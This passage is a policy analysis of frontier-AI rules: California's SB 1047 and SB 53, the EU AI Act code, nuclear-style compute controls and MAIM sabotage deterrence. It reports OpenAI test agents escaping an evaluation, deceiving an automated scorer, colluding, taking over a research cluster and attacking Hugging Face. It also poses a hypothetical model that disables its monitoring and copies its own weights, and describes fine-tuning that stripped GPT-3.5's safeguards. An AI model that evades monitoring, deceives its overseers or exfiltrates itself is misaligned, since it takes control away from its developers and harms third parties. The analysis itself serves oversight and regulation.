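On weapons, SB 53's test depends on what the model contributes, which is close to a test of uplift. Both SB 53 and SB 1047 exclude information that people can get elsewhere, but a smaller AI model could have counted as an alternative source under SB 1047. SB 53 rules out every foundation model (any general-purpose model trained on broad data) as a source, so a developer can't excuse a dangerous answer by pointing to a weaker chatbot that gives the same one.

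SB 53 is narrower on cyberattacks than SB 1047, which covered a model that told a criminal exactly how to attack the power grid. Under SB 53, the model has to act without meaningful human oversight, so an attack that a criminal closely directs seems to fall outside the definition, however many people it kills. This is a strange omission, since human-directed hacking is one of the better-documented dangers.

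The main addition in SB 53 is evasion of control. SB 1047 covered a model that escaped control mostly where its conduct would have been a crime if a person had done it. SB 53 doesn't require a crime, so it would cover a model that evaded its operators' control and accidentally crashed a hospital network, killing 60 patients.

SB 53 therefore covers the causes in both framings, as Biden's 2023 executive order did, but it adds numerical thresholds. Its casualty threshold of 51 people, about one in every 160 million alive, is tiny compared with extinction. It is still high enough to exclude the 2001 anthrax letters, which caused 22 casualties, unless the property damage passed $1 billion. The words "single incident" also exclude the accumulative risk that Kasirzadeh describes, in which many smaller harms add up to a collapse.

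Some of SB 1047's supporters were worried about extinction. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a June hearing, opens with a letter in which current and former employees of frontier AI companies warn of loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction". The bill's findings mention only weapons and cyberattacks. Like the White House accord, SB 53 gives a company no stricter duties when the danger is extinction than when it is a single very bad accident, though a prosecutor can prove that its threshold of 51 casualties has been met.

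### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training a model, a developer had to secure it against theft, write a detailed safety protocol, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping training and every copy of the model under the developer's control. A shutdown couldn't have stopped copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers.

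The protocol would have had to describe when the developer would use the shutdown, which would have left that decision to the company. But the company could not have released a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, or used it internally except for training, reasonable evaluation and legal compliance. From 2026 an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year, and companies would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the Attorney General.

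The liability rules gave the bill its force. It required developers to take reasonable care. Following their own protocol was relevant but not decisive, so a company that faithfully followed a poor protocol could still have lost in court. The Attorney General could seek damages, an injunction, and in serious cases a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the maximum penalties would be $100 million and $300 million.

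### Why Newsom vetoed it

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model, whether or not the system was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions. He wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science".

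Newsom was right about small models, at least in biology, where SB 1047 lacked the lower compute threshold that Biden's executive order set. But that is a reason to add small models to the bill, and it doesn't justify leaving large ones without rules in the meantime.

The objection about settings is weaker. Someone can ask a chatbot about nerve agents from home, and a model could escape its developer before being deployed. Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, argues that development is the only workable stage at which to act, because nobody can enforce restrictions on how people use a dangerous system once it exists. He goes too far on misuse, since companies can at least block and ban customers of models they host. His argument is much more convincing for open-weight models and for loss of control.

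The most serious disagreement was about evidence. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, said in a California State Senate press release that catastrophic threats may appear quickly, and called the veto a "dangerous gamble with the public's safety". Courthouse News reported that Wiener described it as a setback for people who think AI developers need oversight. Newsom had a reasonable case in September 2024, because RAND and OpenAI had found no statistically significant uplift that January and no swarm of agents had attacked a company.

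This summer's break-ins make his position look worse, but SB 1047 might not have prevented them. Its ban on using risky models exempted reasonable evaluation, and OpenAI's agents escaped during an evaluation. The duty of reasonable care had no such exemption, so the Attorney General could have challenged the sandbox in court. The bill would have been most useful just after the break-ins, because it required developers to report safety incidents. These included a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request, if that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. On 20 July OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, so its report would probably have been due on 23 July.

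### What SB 53 kept

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). It uses the same 10^26 threshold, without the minimum cost, and puts most of its duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It leaves out the shutdown capability, the ban on risky releases, the compulsory audits and the Attorney General's claim for damages. A large developer instead has to:

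- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it
- publish a report with each new model, summarising its risk assessments and any outside testing
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally, by default every three months
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury

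The law also protects employees who report dangers. The largest penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it.

Newsom's objection to large-model thresholds applies to SB 53, which he signed, as much as to SB 1047, which he vetoed. But a mistake does less harm under SB 53, because it is a disclosure law. If it covers a harmless model, the developer writes some unnecessary reports, whereas SB 1047 could have kept the model off the market. SB 53 also requires the state's Department of Technology to review the thresholds every year.

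The provisions on internal use are the best part of SB 53. A company's framework has to cover the risk that a model will evade oversight inside the company, which most rules about releases miss. SB 53 also makes the framework legally binding, where it would otherwise be voluntary. But the company writes the framework itself and can weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

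Three experts who led a study for Newsom after the veto praised the law for moving towards "trust but verify", in the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). But the law relies more on trust than on verification, because a framework has to describe how the developer uses outside assessors, but developers don't have to let an auditor in. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. TechNet and other trade groups still opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, according to a later analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

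California's incident rules have a large gap. Most kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents hurt nobody, and most of their deception was aimed at an automated scorer, so a lawyer could plausibly argue that the law didn't require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face.

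New York's legislature approved a similar measure, the RAISE Act, before Newsom signed SB 53, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has its own measure, SB 315. A company that sells nationwide will have to follow the strictest state's rule on each point, which gives it a good reason to ask Congress for one standard. SB 53 lets California accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule if one is adopted.

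### The four risks in the EU code

The AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) details how a company can meet those duties. Signing is voluntary, but companies must obey the Act either way. According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, Elon Musk's AI company accepted only the safety and security chapter, and Meta hasn't signed.

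Every signatory has to assess four risks:

- CBRN: enabling attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons easier for malicious people to develop or by increasing the damage they could do.
- Loss of control: people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".
- Cyber offence: enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation: enabling the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at powerful decision-makers.

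The EU code's list is broader than California's. It includes CBRN accidents, human-directed cyberattacks, and manipulation, which has no counterpart in SB 53. Manipulation fits both framings, because a political operative could use a model to mislead voters, and RAND's team thought an AI trying to wipe out humanity would need to persuade or deceive people.

The code also sets no threshold for deaths. The Act defines systemic risk by its significant impact on the EU market, through a model's reach or its effects on health, safety, security, rights or society as a whole. This can include both extinction and harms that kill nobody. The standard is vaguer than California's, but it doesn't make 51 deaths different in kind from 50.

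Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, points out that officials are writing "loss of control" into laws without a shared understanding of it. SB 53 uses the phrase in its list of incidents but doesn't define it. The European definition is much looser than the one in the International AI Safety Report, since it covers a model that escapes reliable control for only an afternoon. The looser definition seems right for a regulator, who should hear about brief failures before a permanent one occurs. The code also lists a tendency to collude with other AI systems as a possible source of risk, and hundreds of OpenAI's agents did so a year later.

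### How a company decides that a risk is acceptable

For each of the four risks, a provider works through the same cycle:

1. It writes scenarios for how the harm could happen.
2. It gathers evidence, including tests of what the model can do and how it tends to behave. The code gives uplift studies with human participants as one example.
3. It estimates how likely and how severe the harm is.
4. It compares the result with risk tiers that it has defined in advance. The tiers must be measurable and based at least partly on capabilities, and the model must not yet have reached the highest.
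5. It decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for poor tests, later improvements and safeguards that fail.
6. If the risk isn't acceptable, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

The tiers resemble the capability thresholds in company policies, and the company still chooses them. A signatory can't drop any of the four risks from its list, the way Anthropic dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from its thresholds, but it has a lot of freedom to decide how much risk to accept. By the time it releases a model, the company must normally send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report is effectively a safety case, because it must justify in detail why the company accepts the risks and give the conditions under which that justification would fail.

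The security rules also address misalignment. They count AI models themselves among the possible "insider threats", along with disgruntled employees, and they cover a model that copies its own weights out of storage. However, a company needn't protect a model that is less capable than one anybody can download. This exemption is sensible for theft, since a thief could download the better model instead, but it makes less sense for a model that might copy itself out.

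CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this part of the code the clearest account yet of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. It may also matter outside Europe. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws mainly on the code and secondarily on SB 53, which suggests a company could satisfy both with one document.

### The Commission's powers

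The Act's duties for these models began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, run its own evaluations and require corrective steps, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) adds that evaluations can take place before release. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, while California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

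*Article 93* of the EU AI Act covers the strongest measures. The European Commission can ask a provider to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the provider to restrict a model's sale, withdraw it or recall it.

The European Commission began using its investigatory powers under the EU AI Act by sending companies requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set of requests, sent to recipients including developers of some of the most advanced models, asked about safety, security and outside evaluations. Another set went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published proper summaries of their training data. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August.

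The summer's break-ins are a harder test, as the title of Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) suggests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Politics may make the Commission cautious. Soares reports that when the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which wants early enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

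### Two dangerous models under both regimes

Suppose an American company with over $500 million in revenue is training a model using more than 10^26 operations. The company has signed the EU code and plans to sell the model in California and Europe.

In one version of the story, tests halfway through training show that the model gives expert-level help with making a nerve agent. SB 53 already applies, because its definition of a developer includes anyone who has started training a frontier model. The company has to follow its own framework, which might call for better filters. SB 53 allows the company to release the model if the framework does, but the company must publish a summary of its assessment when it does so.

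Under the EU code, the company may continue developing the model only if it judges the risk acceptable. It probably can continue, because the obvious safeguards against a weapons risk, such as filters, customer checks and secure storage, don't require it to stop training. Before release, it has to complete the full cycle of risk assessment and mitigation and justify its conclusion to the AI Office, which would be very hard if it planned to publish the weights.

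In the other version, the model gives no weapons help, but during an internal project it disables its monitoring and copies itself onto another company's servers, and nobody is hurt. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers evasion of control, so the framework should have anticipated this. But the developer has to report the incident only if the model used deception and the event shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If the model exploited an existing security gap without deceiving anyone, the incident might never appear in the state's records.

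The EU code counts a model copying its own weights out of the company's systems as a serious cybersecurity breach. The company must report the breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, and later send a root-cause analysis. It must then reconsider whether the risk of continuing is acceptable, and filters on customers' questions won't help show that the risk is acceptable.

| | SB 53 | EU code |
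| --- | --- | --- |
| When planning duties begin | When training starts | Within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release |
| Weapons help found in testing | Follow own framework, disclose at release | Continue or release only if the risk is acceptable |
| Attack with the model's help kills 40 people and injures no others | Probably no report | Report within 10 days |
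| The same attack kills 60 | Report within 15 days | Report within 10 days |
| Model escapes, nobody hurt | Report only in some cases of deception | Report within 5 days |

Neither California's regime nor the EU's gives officials a clear power to stop training. California can penalise a company for breaking its own framework. But if that framework promised a pause and the company kept training, the penalty for that violation would be at most $1 million, which is little to a company that can afford to train a frontier model. SB 1047 would have come closer by letting the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction against a developer that trained without the required protections.

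The EU code commits signatories to stop development when they judge the risk unacceptable. But it requires the full assessment only before release, with lighter tests at points the company chooses during training, so the company may not discover in time that it should stop. The Commission could perhaps request a pause as a way of reducing a risk, though Article 93 doesn't mention pauses. Its power to withdraw or recall a model doesn't help when the model has never been on sale. It is also doubtful whether the Act covers a model that a company never intends to sell, such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

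## Proposals to control AI as nuclear technology is controlled

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both suggested the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model for AI. Its inspectors have access to nuclear facilities even in countries whose governments would rather keep them out. California and the EU can regulate companies that do business there, but neither can send inspectors into a data centre in China. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the proposals to copy the IAEA in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

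### How nuclear control works

The hardest part of building a nuclear bomb is getting the material. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Most power stations need 3% to 5%, and bombs usually contain about 90%. Raising the percentage, called enrichment, takes a large plant that few countries can build. The alternative is plutonium, which forms inside reactors and then has to be separated from the spent fuel.

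Governments control nuclear weapons largely by keeping track of the material needed to make them. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, most countries have promised not to acquire such weapons. They declare their nuclear material and facilities to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check the declarations by examining records, taking samples, sealing containers and installing cameras. In exchange, these countries get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises have promised to work towards disarmament.

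The IAEA tries to detect whether anyone has diverted enough material for one bomb, which it puts at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. It can't force a country to comply and can only report violations to the UN Security Council. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Still, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and many others could have built them.

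### Chips in place of uranium

In the AI proposals, advanced chips take the place of uranium, because training a frontier model requires a great many of them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons for controlling computing power instead of data or algorithms. Large training runs need buildings and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Governments can deny chips to particular buyers. Officials can also count the calculations used in training, which gives a rough measure of what the resulting model can do.

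| Nuclear control | Proposed equivalent for AI | Main difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enriched uranium | Advanced chips | Chips give off no radiation, so they are harder to find |
| Enrichment plants | Large data centres | The same building can serve ordinary customers |
| Declarations and inspections | Chip registers, reports of training runs, inspections | A sample shows how enriched uranium is, but a chip carries no trace of what it trained |
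| Export restrictions | Chip export controls | A finished model can cross a border without any chips |
| Civilian nuclear technology in return for restraint | A share in AI's benefits in return for restraint | The civilian product may itself be the danger |

Some proposals copy the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as well as the inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Haydn Belfield has suggested an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA and a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the NPT. In Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", member countries would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits widely, and restrict supplies to countries that stayed out.

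The nuclear bargain, in which countries give up the bomb but can still have nuclear power, may be harder to copy for AI than the inspections. It is possible because a power station isn't a weapon. If the fear is a superintelligence that nobody can control, there is no safe civilian version to offer in exchange, although members could still share less capable systems. The bargain works better if the fear is bioterrorism, since a hospital can benefit from an AI model that refuses to discuss how to make a virus more dangerous.

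### Horowitz and Kahn's three differences

One of Horowitz and Kahn's objections is that AI is far more general than nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the bomb is by far the technology's most important use in world politics. AI has uses in almost every industry. They accept that it might help somebody make a weapon, but argue that a physics PhD might too, and governments don't regulate degrees like weapons.

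The comparison with degrees is imperfect, because a PhD takes years to earn and graduates, unlike AI models, cannot be copied. Still, because AI has so many uses, controlling all of it would be far more burdensome than controlling all enriched uranium. This is a weaker objection to controls that cover only the largest training runs, which few companies can afford.

Horowitz and Kahn also argue that AI has no excludable input, meaning one that suppliers can reliably keep from others. Advanced chips come closest, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. But Horowitz and Kahn expect Chinese companies to catch up in time. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a developer needs, and smugglers already get around export controls.

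*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a network, broken up by the US Department of Justice, that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At roughly $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, while the largest AI clusters of the time had 100,000 or more. One such network could therefore equip a respectable laboratory but not a rival to the biggest American companies, although investigators presumably don't catch every network.

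Enriched uranium and advanced chips are scarce for similar reasons. Uranium ore is fairly common, but few countries can enrich it, just as few companies can make advanced chips. The main difference between AI and nuclear weapons is that stolen model weights, unlike a stolen bomb, can be copied as many times as the thief likes.

Their remaining objection is that AI's strategic value is continuous. Even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, but an older AI model is merely worse than a newer one. They concede that superintelligence might be different if it gave its creator a lasting lead, though they call the concept unproven. The objection won't persuade people with the existential-risk framing, because that is the case they worry about. It isn't decisive against the CBRN framing either, because a terrorist only needs a model good enough to get him past the step he is stuck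 on, and such a model stays dangerous after better ones come out.

Horowitz and Kahn would rather copy bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets common standards for air travel. These bodies are good models for most uses of AI, but they work less well against anyone who wants to hide. Airlines have reason to follow the rules because they generally want their planes to be safe and to land in other countries, while a government with a secret superintelligence project has no such reason.

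### Could inspectors check the chips?

Mauricio Baker's 2023 study of nuclear arms control, as summarised in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), is the most direct reply to the second objection. Baker argues that checking compliance with an AI treaty could become about as manageable as checking compliance with nuclear agreements if inspectors focus on hardware and governments prepare the methods in advance.

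Ansari assessed 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or enforcing limits on compute. Cloud companies' billing records are usable now, since they already show who rented how many chips and for how long, but they don't cover a company's or government's own machines. Electricity use can reveal a very large data centre but would not reveal a small training run. Training BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, used an average of about 150 kilowatts, no more than a large office building might use.

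Software can also recognise AI training by its pattern of activity, with 95% accuracy in tests where nobody was trying to hide the training. But if 100 out of 10,000 large computing jobs train AI models, and the software gets 5% of each kind wrong, about five in six alarms would be false. It would flag 95 of the 100 training jobs and 495 of the other 9,900. Ansari found no systematic tests of how well the software works against people who disguise their training.

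A treaty would benefit most from chips that securely count their own calculations. Nvidia's H100 already has counters, but they are meant for debugging and are easy to tamper with. Secure versions would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become common. If work had started in April 2026, when Ansari published the assessment, secure counters would become common between late 2031 and early 2034. By then, the chip industry may no longer be concentrated enough for a few governments to require them.

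Ansari argues that these chips need only be tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof, like the IAEA's seals. This standard is sensible because a broken seal gives inspectors a reason to ask questions while there is still time to act, even though it doesn't prove that anyone is building a bomb.

Even a perfect count of chips would miss some dangers. An inspector at OpenAI in July would have found every chip accounted for while the company's agents were breaking into Hugging Face. A specialised biology model might be dangerous even if it used far too little compute to attract attention, which Biden recognised by setting a lower threshold for such models. Tracking compute is most useful for finding projects that need a huge amount of it, so international controls on compute suit the fear of superintelligence better than the fear of bioterrorism.

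### What the failed Baruch Plan teaches

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. An international body would have controlled the raw materials for nuclear energy and held a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The Americans would have given up their own bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its first bomb three years later.

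Hatz reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and found that researchers mostly treat the Baruch Plan as a warning. One of these works, by Boudreaux and colleagues, concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. An AI treaty that froze development while American companies were ahead would raise the same suspicion in Beijing. Boudreaux and colleagues also argue that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. They doubt a comparable AI agreement is likely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would look like.

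The history of the atomic bomb also suggests that secrecy does little to delay rivals. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first bombs, despite its tight security. In another of the reviewed works, Ord concludes that AI developers shouldn't rely on a secret lead to give them time for safety research just before they build powerful AI, because their rivals would probably be close behind.

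Hatz found that the comparison has three main uses. People can use it to find theories of deterrence and arms control, to avoid approaches that failed, and to make radical proposals respectable, because serious people in the 1940s considered handing the most dangerous technology in the world to an international body. None of these uses requires AI to be much like uranium. Hatz thinks it is useful even to learn that a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI.

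This is a good defence of studying the comparison, but it gives the policy little support. Someone could study nuclear history and conclude that an IAEA for AI would fail, which would be a reason not to build one. Hatz reports that most analyses stress the model's limits. Software is harder to track than nuclear material, private companies do most of the work, and nothing has united governments about AI as the bombing of Hiroshima did about nuclear weapons.

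Some of the reviewed works examine how nuclear power stations are regulated instead, and this approach may be more useful in the near term. Under modern nuclear safety rules, an operator must show that certain risks stay below a set level before proceeding. A similar rule for AI would require a safety case, which could cover tests inside a company as well as products on sale. A single country can adopt such a rule without a treaty.

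### Deterrence by sabotage

If the NPT was possible only after mutual vulnerability, the same may be true of AI agreements. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, starts from roughly this idea. Hendrycks organised the 2023 statement on extinction, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI when the paper came out.

"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes nonproliferation against terrorists who might use AI as an expert hacker or virologist. Governments would track AI chips as they track enriched uranium. The paper also proposes deterrence against any state that races to build superintelligence. A third part of the strategy, competitiveness, is meant to keep the United States strong in AI.

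"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a deterrent called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, under which neither superpower dared to launch a nuclear attack because the other could still destroy it in return. Under MAIM, if one country seems about to gain an overwhelming lead in AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. They might begin with covert interference in a training run, go on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres. Rivals have a motive to act even if they expect the country to keep control of its superintelligence, because it could then dominate them, and losing control would endanger everyone.

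Critics doubt that anyone could tell when to act. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that a missile launch is unmistakable, while AI improves in small steps. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a country crosses a usable red line when a huge number of AI systems start developing the next generation without people. They think it would then take months or years to reach superintelligence, so rivals would have time to respond. They also argue that deterrence can work even if the threshold is somewhat vague. American generals have never specified exactly how bad a cyberattack must be to provoke a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid.

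The point about vagueness is reasonable, but rivals would still need to know roughly how close a project was to the line. Anthropic, which has access to all its own records, has told investors that it hasn't always recognised faster progress immediately. A foreign intelligence service would have much less information. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised senior American officials in January 2025. This was partly because the Chinese company had relied on better algorithms instead of enormous numbers of chips, so spies who only counted chips would have missed its progress.

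False alarms are just as serious. Suppose a government thinks there is a probability *p* that its rival is about to gain total dominance, which would do it harm *L*. Sabotage would work with probability *s*, and the expected harm from attempting it, including the risk of war, is *C*. The government should attack if *p* × *s* × *L* is greater than *C*. If *L* is 100, *s* is one half and *C* is 20, it should attack once *p* exceeds 40%. If it considers the danger existential and sets *L* at 1,000, it should attack once *p* exceeds 4%. Believing the danger is existential makes a government's threat of sabotage credible, but also makes the government more likely to start a war over poor evidence.

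In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) question whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. They argue that a country loses its programme whether it stops to avoid sabotage or carries on and is sabotaged, but carrying on leaves some chance of winning. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even if a determined rival kept going, because the rival would have to spend heavily on defending itself and might choose less risky methods. They make a fair case for MAIM as a way to slow a rival down, but they give up much of the claim that it works as a deterrent.

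It is also unclear whether sabotage would succeed. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that data centres are huge, hot and hard to hide, and that security at most AI companies is lax. Their point about security gained support this summer, when OpenAI's own test agents took over one of its research clusters. But a cyberattack might only delay the project, and Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States said in 2018 that it might respond to a severe enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

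MAIM also depends on the projects staying vulnerable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if developers made the projects very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, rivals could threaten only missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. This is hard to reconcile with the other half of the strategy, which requires companies to guard their models against theft. A company could perhaps protect the weights while leaving the building exposed, but in practice thieves could probably enter any network that foreign saboteurs can.

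MAIM is more convincing as a prediction than as a policy. Governments that believed a rival was about to dominate them forever might well try sabotage, whatever analysts recommended. Hendrycks and Khoja reasonably argue that many of the risks come from the race and would exist without MAIM. Their best proposals are for rivals to discuss red lines and let each other verify their activities. These are worthwhile arms control measures, but governments can pursue them without first threatening to attack each other.

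### Restriction or resilience

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. His alternative relies mainly on resilience, including stronger cybersecurity, better protection for infrastructure such as the power grid, and plans for recovering from disasters. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment gives one country total power. He thinks a series of separate attacks and accidents is the greater danger. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who want governments to ignore extinction forecasts, also favour resilience in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*.

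RAND has published other versions of the idea this year. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that damaging AI incidents may become a permanent feature of life, so a country should judge its success by the benefits that remain after accounting for the harm from accidents and misuse.

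MAIM works only if rivals can disable data centres, whereas Mazarr suggests making them resilient by hiding, dispersing and hardening them, so that nobody is tempted to try. His approach seems less likely to start a war, but an AI system spread across many hidden and redundant sites would also be harder for its own operators to shut down, a drawback he doesn't discuss. Anyone who fears loss of control more than Chinese missiles might prefer a system that runs at fewer sites.

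Restriction and resilience are easier to combine against misuse. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves describe nonproliferation as a way to gain time to build resilience, but that time may be too short. For example, if a restriction delays a dangerous capability by six months and replacing vulnerable hospital software takes five years, the delay covers a tenth of the time needed. The delay may still be worthwhile, but the replacement work has to start straight away.

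Resilience would do little against a hostile superintelligence. Each vaccine helps against one virus, and a superintelligence could presumably make another virus. Mazarr's case therefore depends on his prediction that progress will be gradual. If he is wrong, better cybersecurity won't be enough, and the people who wanted to restrict development will have been right.

### The test of open-weight models

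Open-weight models force a choice, because a developer can't take one back after publishing it.

| Approach | What it would permit | What it depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nonproliferation | Open-weight models that lack an expert virologist's skill | Restraint by every developer near the frontier |
| Resilience | Most open-weight models | Defences that improve faster than the models |
| Hardware safeguards | Wide publication of weights, with limits on large jobs that run on unverified chips | Secure chips that are still years away |

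Hendrycks and colleagues oppose releasing open-weight models that have an expert virologist's abilities. This position is moderate because it leaves most open models alone. Supporters of resilience would be more willing to release even models with these abilities and focus on vaccines and DNA screening. People who fear an AI takeover would worry less about a model's virology skills than about whether anyone could shut it down once copies were running around the world.

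Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, defends open models on behalf of countries that can't train their own. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China about 15%. Most other countries can either adapt somebody else's open model or send their data to a foreign company. Gomes argues that if rich countries restrict open models without offering an alternative, people will turn to smuggled chips, unapproved tools and providers outside Western rules, with nobody checking.

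The argument about dependence is good, but the evidence that restriction merely moves the danger elsewhere is weaker. Gomes cites a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Office workers secretly using chatbots to write reports is little evidence of what terrorists would do, and a restriction that fails to stop most people can still stop some dangerous ones.

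Gomes also points out that closed models have a similar weakness. Researchers removed the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by retraining it on as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20, through a service OpenAI offered customers. But OpenAI could watch for such requests, refuse them or withdraw the service, which no developer can do with a model on somebody else's computer. The proposed remedy, chips that verify what they are running, is one of the least mature technologies in Ansari's assessment, and it wouldn't affect the millions of ordinary chips already in use.

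How long restriction can work depends on how far open models lag behind the best closed ones. Wildeford and Delaney estimate that China was about six months behind the United States from 2022 to 2025, and Arnold notes that leading Chinese companies increasingly publish their models' weights. The six-month estimate compares countries, so it is only a rough guide to how far open models lag, and the lag could be longer or shorter for a particular skill. If open models do lag by about six months, an American ban on open-weight models would keep a new capability from the public for roughly that long after American companies developed it.

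By that reckoning, we may already have passed the line Hendrycks and colleagues drew, at least judging by test scores. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 was outscoring most individual expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. An open-weight model would have done the same by about October 2025 with a six-month lag, or by October 2026 with an eighteen-month lag. The laboratory trial showed that high test scores don't necessarily translate into practical help, so the more dangerous point may still lie ahead. Developers could also try to leave hazardous biology out of an open model's training.

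A longer delay would need China's agreement, but Chinese companies gain customers and influence by publishing their models. The American and Chinese governments share an interest in keeping pathogens away from terrorists, and Mazarr suggests they coordinate on this. An agreement limited to models with dangerous biological capabilities would restrict each country much less than a general ban on open weights, and neither would have to give up its position in the AI race.

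## Proposals to halt or slow the development of superintelligence

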